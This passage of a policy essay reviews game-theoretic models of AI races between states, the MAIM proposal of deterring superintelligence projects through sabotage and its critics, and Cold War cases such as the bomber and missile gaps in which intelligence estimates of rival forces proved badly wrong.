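| Underestimates the follower | 0.5 | 1.0 | Follower | 70%, or about 30% if the follower knows how cautious the leader is |

If the leader overestimates the follower, the danger doubles and the leader gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. Winning would not reveal the mistake, because the leader could easily believe it won by hurrying. If the leader underestimates the follower, it loses the race, and the danger then depends on what the follower knows. A follower that expects the leader to choose a safety level of 0.6 keeps its own at 0.3 and wins. If it learns that the leader has chosen a higher level, it can raise its own to nearly 0.7 and still win.

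This ranking depends on enmity. When enmity is at its highest (e = 1), neither of the leader's errors is clearly worse. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent when the leader judges the follower correctly, 90 per cent when it overestimates the follower, and between 80 and 100 per cent when it underestimates the follower.

The follower can also misjudge the gap. With an enmity of 0.5, a follower that underestimates the leader and thinks it trails by only 0.1 cuts its safety to 0.1. It then overtakes a leader that had judged everything correctly, and causes a disaster with 90 per cent probability. A follower that overestimates the leader and thinks it trails by 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.5 and loses, and the probability of disaster stays at 40 per cent. These figures are so stark partly because the model's leader leaves no margin for error, whereas a real government might leave one.

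Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also cite another model to warn that overestimating a rival may lead a state to invest too much in capability, which would increase the risk. As a historical example, they say the Manhattan Project pressed ahead partly because Washington did not know how much progress Germany had made. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so fear of a German bomb cannot be the whole explanation.

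### When a small lead settles little

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. Two states draw their capabilities at random, choose their safety and lose some speed by it, as before, but the state that performs better is now only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness, m. The chance that state 1 wins is

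e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, and e here is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. Suppose state 1 is ahead by 0.1. If m is 0, it wins half the time. If m is 6, it wins about 65 per cent of the time, and if m is 50, it almost always wins. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Learning about a rival has two opposite effects. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon safety to win. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger and the race is safer if both capabilities are public. When it is high, the second is stronger and the race is safer if each state knows only its own capability.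 In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, but the paper calls such complete ignorance unrealistic.

So the model does not imply that governments should stop measuring one another's AI. Publishing results or inviting inspection should make a race safer early in a technology's development, when luck matters a lot, but could make it more dangerous near the finish.

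Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races, including the missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force, which privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, continued the race. By 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the United States built up its missiles because it thought its own capability was low and couldn't see its rival's. This does not quite fit, since the Air Force had a mistaken estimate of Soviet strength, which their model doesn't allow for. Overestimation can't explain the whole build-up either, since the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead.

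The satellite race began with the opposite error. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After Sputnik revealed the error, he revived the programme, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958, less than four months later. The paper cites the case as evidence that states race hardest when they know they are close. A model in which each state chooses its level of safety only once can't represent the change in American priorities after Sputnik.

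States can misjudge how decisive a race is as well as how capable their rival is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible and could estimate how long it would take. The Americans then sharply increased funding and paid relatively less attention to safety. A government that wrongly believes AI has reached that stage will cut corners on safety even if it has judged its rival's capability correctly. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against hype about rapid, certain progress. They add that a state might cut corners because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive, even if it doesn't think so itself.

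How much the rival fears a disaster may also matter. In an extension of the model, a state that cares more about accidents becomes less careful when it races against one that cares less. It would presumably do the same if it merely believed that its rival cared less. Danger rises when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each state then gains less from its own caution.

### Choosing between a race and a pause

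More recent models replace the continuous choice of safety level with a choice between two policies. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two identical countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs for the added risk.

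The outcome depends on whether the extra benefit a country expects from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than the cost c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, this benefit is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 3, each country prefers a normal pace as long as the other keeps to one. But if the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost anyway, so the best response is to accelerate too, however large c is.

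In this second situation, a country's estimate of its rival can decide the outcome, although Abraham and colleagues do not pursue the point. With these numbers, a country should accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival is accelerating is above one in three. Suppose the true chance is 20 per cent but its intelligence agencies estimate 50 per cent. The country accelerates, and once the rival notices, it has reason to accelerate too. A country that underestimates the chance will keep to a normal pace and may fall behind.

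In Abraham and colleagues' model, when the countries choose repeatedly, each can keep the other to a normal pace by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. They note that the threat works only if a country can detect that its rival has accelerated. A country that wrongly concluded its rival had accelerated would also carry out the threat.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that pausing work on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. In their model, a state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The outcome depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which it can exceed. If C is high enough, both states pause. If it is low, both race, which is most likely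 when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence leaves more room for a pause. With two equal rivals and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, a joint pause is stable under the formulas in their appendix once C reaches about 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to 0.8. It also lowers the C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, from about 8.9 to 2.2.

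The uncertainty here is about superintelligence, not the rival, so the result is not evidence that misjudging a rival is harmless. It is a loose measure even of doubt about superintelligence, because one of the two states always wins in the formulas, and greater uncertainty only makes it harder to say which. Greater uncertainty is mathematically the same as lower decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who also found that it makes races safer. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap between the rivals would also help a pause, but they offer this as a conjecture for future work.

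Their formulas can still show the effect of a confident mistake about the gap. Each state's threshold for pausing rises with its rival's chance of winning, so overestimating the rival makes either state less willing to pause. Suppose the leader's true advantage is 0.1, uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels above and C is 1. A leader that sees its advantage correctly has a threshold of about 0.4, which is below C, so it will join a pause. A leader that thinks the two are level has a threshold of 1.6 and keeps racing. If the two states are in fact level and C is 2, both would keep to a joint pause, but a state that wrongly believes it trails by 0.1 has a threshold of 2.8 and races.

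The earlier model also found that leaders become less careful when they overestimate the follower, but its result for followers was different. In that model, a follower that thought it was far behind did not take more risks. In the later model, such a follower has more reason to race, because it expects to lose if it pauses and is unlikely to cause the catastrophe itself. Other work suggests that the result may depend on how hostile the rivals are. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, one model finds that a larger gap raises the danger between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before making it safe, similarly finds that moderately hostile followers do not use a risky technology until they catch up.

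*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also challenges the case for a pause. It describes a race in which fear of coming second makes players deploy early, however large the catastrophe they would share. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful answer because, in their model, a state that pauses lowers the risk for everyone, itself included. If a less careful rival would create the same danger anyway, a larger catastrophe gives a state no reason to hold back. Estimates of how careful the rival is may then matter as much as estimates of how advanced it is.

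### What the models leave out

In most of these models, players may lack information, but they know the true odds, so they are right on average. Abraham and colleagues go further and give both countries the same information and perceptions. They list incomplete information and differing perceptions among the things future work should add. The effects of overestimation and underestimation worked out above therefore depend on putting numbers into formulas meant for well-informed players, and a model that included bias from the start could give different answers.

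The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies set much of the pace of AI development, and, as Roussel and colleagues note, American leaders face elections every four years. Because the models describe a race between two states that each want only to win safely, they can't represent a laboratory that exaggerates a foreign rival to win government support.

Most models of technology races don't include war as an outcome. Competitors choose between speed and safety, and the worst result is an unintended disaster. Abraham and colleagues count conflict between great powers among the risks of acceleration, but only as part of the single cost c, which both countries incur when AGI arrives. In their model, a rival can't respond to an acceleration by attacking. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND,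 includes that possibility. Root begins with a single round between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side does best by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and possible preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

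## What strategists conclude about sabotage and preventive attack

Root's model allows for an attack on a rival's AI programme, but it leaves out how a government would know when to attack, what it would target and how the rival would respond. Analysts at several research institutes have addressed these questions in essays and reports.

The strategists' arguments are limited evidence. A careful argument can show what a government would have to believe before an attack made sense to it, and whether a strategy would still work if some of those beliefs were wrong, but not how often governments hold such beliefs. There is no known case of a state attacking another to stop it from building superintelligence, so any probability an analyst gives is a considered guess. The analysts are also less independent of one another than the number of publications suggests. Karl Mueller of RAND contributed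 to three of the works discussed here, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the proposal that most of them debate, edits the magazine that published both a leading critique of it and his reply.

### How MAIM would keep the peace

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang of Scale AI. As Delaney points out, they are making both a prediction and a recommendation. They predict that great powers will sabotage a rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, and they recommend that governments organise this threat so that it keeps the peace. The argument has four steps:

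1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals understand this and watch one another's AI projects closely.
3. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance disables the project. It starts with covert interference in training runs and goes on, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres.
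4. Each state expects this, so none makes the bid.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. But a state would retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear strike, while it would sabotage an AI project on the basis of a forecast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

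*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an arrangement similar to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. MAIM requires a good estimate of the rival's AI at every step.

| Step | What a state must estimate | If its estimate is too low | If its estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
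| 1. Dominance | What superintelligence would let a rival do | It ignores a real threat | It prepares to attack over a technology that would not have defeated it |
| 2. Watching | The rival's level and trend, and what its data centres are for | The rival succeeds unnoticed | It takes ordinary computing for a bid for dominance |
| 3. Sabotage | How well the project would survive an attack, and how hard the rival would hit back | It starts a fight that is costlier than it expected | It lets a dangerous project continue |
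| 4. Restraint | How willing the rival is to use sabotage | It races on and suffers an attack | It gives up progress it could safely have made |

Overestimation leads towards violence in the first two rows, and underestimation does in the last two. As an example of the fourth row, Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

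### Missing a breakthrough or attacking a cloud service

Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers concentrates on the second step. In his example of a false positive, a state misreads a chip stockpile, overestimates its rival, sabotages a harmless project and invites retaliation. In his example of a false negative, a state overlooks a model architecture, underestimates its rival and does nothing until the rival has superintelligence and global dominance.

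Arnold thinks that underestimating or overestimating a rival could be disastrous, but only overestimating leads directly to fighting. A state that misses its rival's breakthrough loses without a war, unless it discovers the mistake while it can still act. But the fear of missing a breakthrough can also lead to war. Arnold describes a fearful superpower that sees signs its rival is close to a breakthrough and can either wait for better information or attack at once. If it thinks that missing the breakthrough would be fatal, it may attack on weak evidence, just as it might if it had overestimated its rival.

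He gives several reasons to expect such errors besides the difficulty of seeing better methods from outside. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy the result before anyone abroad understands it clearly. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites. Spying also causes trouble of its own, because an agent who can see how a rival trains its models can probably steal the method, and the rival can't tell whether the agent came to watch or to steal.

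Arnold thinks Beijing can assess its rival's AI more easily than Washington can. Security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Open-weight models give Washington some view of Chinese work, but if he is right, the United States is more likely than China to misjudge its rival. China might also spread false evidence of weakness to avoid sabotage, which would at first encourage the United States to underestimate it. If American spies then uncovered the deception, they would have reason to suspect that China was hiding much more.

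*Superintelligence Strategy* says states should distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers, and suggests that AI tools might one day help with inspections. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

Other critics say that even a government that could see a rival's projects clearly would not know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish a rival for crossing it, and concludes that the proposal falls short in its current form. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. Without a similarly clear line for AI, two governments could agree on every fact about a project and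 still disagree about whether it justified sabotage.

### The beliefs that make an attack attractive

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash start with the causes of preventive attack in general. In the passages Clark quotes, they say a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and thinks force would halt its decline at an acceptable cost. They look at four variables: the nature of the expected shift, the effectiveness of the ways to prevent it, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

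For AGI, these variables make an attack more likely when leaders believe the technology will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. None of these beliefs is about how good the rival's models are today.

Suppose a government rates the total harm from attacking a rival, including the risk of a wider war, at 10. It attacks if it expects the attack to prevent more harm than that. The harm it expects to prevent is the probability that the rival is about to reach superintelligence, times the loss the government would suffer as a result, times the chance that the attack works. The table gives the probability of imminent superintelligence above which the government attacks.

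| Expected loss if the rival succeeds | Attack certain to work | Attack works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | Never attacks |
| 40 | 25% | 50% |
| 200 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the true probability that the rival is close is 20 per cent, but the government's spies estimate 40 per cent. Under either estimate, leaders wait if they expect a loss of 20 and attack if they expect a loss of 200. The spies' mistake causes an attack only in the middle row, and only if leaders also expect the attack to work. A government that believes superintelligence decides everything would attack even if it thought the chance that the rival was close was only slightly more than 5 per cent. At that threshold, about 19 attacks in 20 would hit a project that was not about to succeed. Better intelligence about the rival would do little to restrain such a government unless that intelligence was almost conclusive.

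Mueller reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a state might attack because it feared its rival was about to gain that ability. The contributors disagree about how to shorten the period in which such fears can grow. Kreps thinks the main danger is long uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage answers that speed is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

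Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in the three scenarios they consider, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible explanation, based on their variables, is that a state with AGI may believe its new weapons would let it attack without suffering much damage, and it knows what it stands to lose. A state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a prediction.

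If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader's misjudgments are the most worrying. Their ranking puts more weight on a leader that expects the follower to catch up sooner than it will than on the case most discussions of MAIM consider, in which a follower sabotages the leader because it overrates the leader's progress. Such a leader might also underestimate the follower's ability to retaliate, which would make an attack look safer than it was. In the bargaining models, too, a leader had the most reason to attack when it overrated the follower's trend or underrated its level.

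### Would China notice in time?

Delaney examines the case that most discussions of MAIM imagine, in which the United States leads and China decides whether to sabotage it. He breaks the argument into three judgments and gives each a probability:

- There is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If China does expect that, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage.
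- If it does that, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict.

Whether China notices depends partly on how fast AI improves once machines do most of the research. If this takes months or years, Delaney thinks China will probably have time to respond, since it should be able to follow developments inside American companies. A much faster change could catch China unprepared. If progress is much slower, the United States might never gain a lead large enough for China to fear. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could also surprise China, though Delaney thinks this would be unusual because AI has improved steadily so far.

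In Delaney's analysis, China won't attack if it underestimates the American lead and so doesn't see the danger. It also won't attack if it is confident of catching up, perhaps by stealing American models, though he warns that this confidence might be mistaken because China is short of computing power. If China misjudged, it would be dominated, and he leaves open whether that is worse than the alternatives. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much one values a future that China helps to shape.

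Delaney's figures also give a probability of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) for the most dangerous outcome, in which China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down. If China became more alarmed and the first figure rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of this confrontation would rise to about 22 per cent, and the chance that sabotage leads the United States to back down would rise from 25 to 32 per cent. Alarm therefore makes both a negotiated slowdown and a confrontation more likely, whether or not it is justified. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney says they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

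### A balance on a hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that two governments living under MAIM would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither could tell when the other's AI was about to become dangerous. The result, they write in a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Both sides would be prone to worst-case reasoning, because they would have agreed in advance that a bad enough estimate was grounds for attack.

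Their other objections concern whether the threat would work. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the attack. If so, the rival would have to strike early, when its evidence is weakest. Hendrycks and Khoja report a further objection from Rehman and colleagues, that a state that gives up its programme is certain to lose it, while a state that continues loses it only if sabotage succeeds. The threat of sabotage is therefore a weak reason to stop if the programme is all the state would lose.

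Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. With or without MAIM, they argue, governments would have a poor view of one another's AI programmes and fear sudden breakthroughs. A country with a weak programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. On this view, rejecting organised sabotage would leave countries with sabotage or war without any rules.

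The reply is strongest if governments are already close to panic, and Mazarr doubts that they are. When he wrote, American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many uneven steps that never give one side a sudden and complete advantage. If leaders agree, MAIM would have them prepare for attacks they do not currently want to make. Mazarr concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

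Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states can limit the damage of a false alarm by starting small. A cyberattack that interrupts a training run would show concern without starting a war and leave time to talk. If the rival then rejected every demand for openness and fortified its project, they argue, that would confirm its hostile intentions. This last step is doubtful, because a state whose harmless data centre had just been attacked would probably fortify it too. The attacker could easily take that reaction as proof that it had been right to attack.

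Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight, as the red line that justifies disruption. They add that a threat can work without a precise boundary. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. David Abecassis, a critic of their proposal, argues that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts put that transition at months to years.

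The example of cyberattacks supports their case less than it seems to, because a victim knows at once when its power grid has been shut down, even if it is unsure how to respond. An outsider who counts chips and measures electricity use can't tell how much of a laboratory's research is still directed by people. Delaney calls the onset of self-improving AI "quite fuzzy and continuous", and a country could approach it through many small increases in computing power, none of which looks like the moment to intervene. The threat may still make a leader cautious, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but the follower must still make the hardest estimate that MAIM requires.

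### Making mistakes cheaper

A government can also prepare for the chance that its estimate is wrong, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will keep an overwhelming advantage, is dangerous for the United States. Their strategy is for the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, so that it could avoid disaster however AI develops. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

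Such preparations would make either error less harmful. If Washington had underestimated China, it would already have defences in place when China suddenly advanced, and the president would have less reason to strike before it was too late. If Washington had overestimated China, it would have spent too much on protection but attacked nobody. Mazarr similarly proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States keep up in AI, improve its intelligence on Chinese work, and defend, disperse and hide its data centres.

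Secrecy and heavy fortification would make an AI race more dangerous. A state would be more likely to underestimate or overestimate a rival's project if it were concealed, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily fortified race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM may therefore want to put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is going on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became immune to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, a state that wanted to deter its rival could only threaten missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

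Spare power lines, backup computing capacity and air defences around a data centre would make an attack less likely to succeed without concealing what the data centre was for. Mueller classes such measures as denial, and compares them with threatening retaliation and with offering the rival reasons for restraint, such as openness or shared technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Inspections would more directly reduce mistakes about a rival's AI, and people on both sides of the argument want them. Hendrycks and Khoja count verification among the measures that would make MAIM more stable, and Delaney recommends research on it both to those who want the United States to slow down and to those who want it to race ahead.

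## What happened when states misjudged rival forces

Strategists have to imagine the AI crises they fear, but states have often misjudged one another's bombers, missiles and armies. Historians can compare what governments believed about these forces with what their rivals actually had, especially for the Cold War, because the United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet weapons. Analysts both overestimated and underestimated rival forces, even when they could count the weapons, and several times the discovery of one kind of error helped to cause the other.

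### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Truman that the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and would most probably do so by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts, apparently unaware of the test, repeated the old dates in a memorandum. The CIA was right that the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1948, but it badly underestimated how quickly the Soviets would build one.

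Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. In April his advisers completed NSC-68, a policy paper that called for a large military build-up. They treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger because they expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by then. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Garthoff calls that figure somewhat inflated. He adds that the drafters ignored the CIA's judgement that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The CIA abandoned that judgement two months later under pressure from other agencies.

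After underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would get the bomb, Washington overestimated how many bombs it had. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 usable bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. By November the agencies expected it to have 245 by mid-1954 and warned of a "grave danger of war".

Some Americans called for a preventive attack. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. But NSC-68 rejected preventive war, and most of the extra military spending came only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve that invasion, but this would be an effect of the bomb, not of the American forecast. The forecast may even have helped to keep the peace. If Truman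 held back partly because he expected the Soviets to take a long time to get the bomb, as Bas and Coe suggest, an accurate forecast would have removed one of his reasons for restraint.

Garthoff thinks a habit of worst-case reasoning shaped the estimates of this period. Analysts leaned towards the most threatening plausible case because they believed an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would "only bring over insurance". They almost never asked whether the weapons Washington bought in response would lead Moscow to build more.

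### The bomber gap

At a Soviet air show in 1955, American observers saw what looked like at least 20 Bisons, a new heavy bomber apparently able to reach the United States. Allowing for aircraft under repair, they assumed up to 40 might exist. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the estimates, the same ten aircraft had apparently circled and flown past again, and were probably all the Bisons the Soviet Union had built.

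Analysts then carried this error into their forecasts. Between 1955 and 1957 they predicted as many as 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. In the summer of 1956 the new American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet airfields. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the pictures disproved an Air Force claim that almost 100 Bison bombers were already in service.

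Yet more than a year after those flights, the agencies still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. They cut the figure to between 100 and 200 only in the next annual estimate, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide. Photographs had corrected the count of existing bombers within weeks, but the error in the forecast lasted two more years. Photographs of airfields couldn't show what the Soviet government intended to build, and American analysts assumed that Soviet planners wanted an air force like America's.

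The Eisenhower administration sped up B-52 bomber production until the error came to light, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. The error cost money but did not lead directly to a crisis.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

American analysts' forecasts of when the Soviet Union would deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were fairly accurate before Sputnik but bad afterwards. From 1954 to March 1957, they expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff judges roughly correct. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October.

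Sputnik surprised the public more than the intelligence agencies. A U-2 had photographed the launch site in Kazakhstan on 5 August, as Bird and Bird recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, and the agencies had judged earlier in 1957 that Moscow could orbit a satellite that year. But according to the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the agencies had already found in secret that they had underestimated how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM. Sputnik made that mistake public.

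The alarm then affected the secret estimates. US intelligence agencies moved their forecast for the first operational Soviet ICBMs forward to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they forecast up to 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four. Meanwhile, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes and paid for more science education.

By 1959 the analysts were less alarmed, because a panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the summer and had seen only 15. Figures in Parkinson and Potter's CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), show that the forecast of Soviet missile numbers the agencies approved in February 1960 was still far too high.

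| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The lack of evidence for the missiles should have counted for more. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. One CIA official calculated that building 500 missiles and their bases would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force concluded that American spies had missed the missiles. Bird and Bird observe that the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large threat, exaggerated the most, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest figures.

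American analysts had no quick way to tell whether Soviet statements were true. In June 1959 two CIA officials believed Khrushchev when he lied about mass-producing missiles. In January 1960 he announced that his armed forces had 3.6 million men, some 700,000 fewer than the Americans thought, and the agencies took months to conclude that he was right.

The search for evidence also caused a crisis. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that the CIA had sent to photograph suspected missile sites. The flights over the Soviet Union ended, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Parkinson and Potter believe that if the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had completed his route, his photographs would have identified launch sites and cast doubt on the forecasts a year earlier.

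Satellites settled the matter in 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British. At the start of September, US agencies' estimates of the Soviet force in mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" ICBMs to 125, according to a memorandum that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Later that month, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they agreed on 10 to 25 launchers and claimed to be on "firmer ground" than ever before. That estimate was still several times too high.

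### From the missile gap to Cuba

The overestimate could have made a crisis more dangerous. In an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts expected Soviet missiles to pose "an extremely dangerous threat" to American bomber bases by 1961. In a crisis, a president who believed this might have felt pressure to use the bombers before losing them. In the summer of 1961, when Khrushchev was threatening to force the Western powers out of Berlin, President Kennedy's analysts still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. They corrected the estimate in time to expose Khrushchev's bluff as the Berlin crisis neared its height.

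Weapons and Warfare recounts a 1967 speech in which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained why the missile build-up continued after 1961. He said the Soviets had few ICBMs when he took office but could build many more, so he ordered more missiles as insurance. He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. When he ordered the missiles, he knew roughly how many the Soviets had but could not predict how many they would build.

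In December 1960, Air Force intelligence warned of a critical 24 months in which the Soviet Union might use its advantage to make the United States choose between war and backing down. A crisis came within that time, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. But Garthoff attributes the crisis to Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down.

Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to overestimate Soviet missile strength. They built more missiles partly for that reason, and a year before the Cuban missile crisis they announced publicly that they were far ahead. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way for Khrushchev to threaten American cities. Historians disagree about how much this mattered to him compared with protecting Cuba from an American invasion, and the United States would probably have been ahead even without the overestimate. The overestimate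 was at most one of several causes of the crisis, and it contributed by widening the real American lead.

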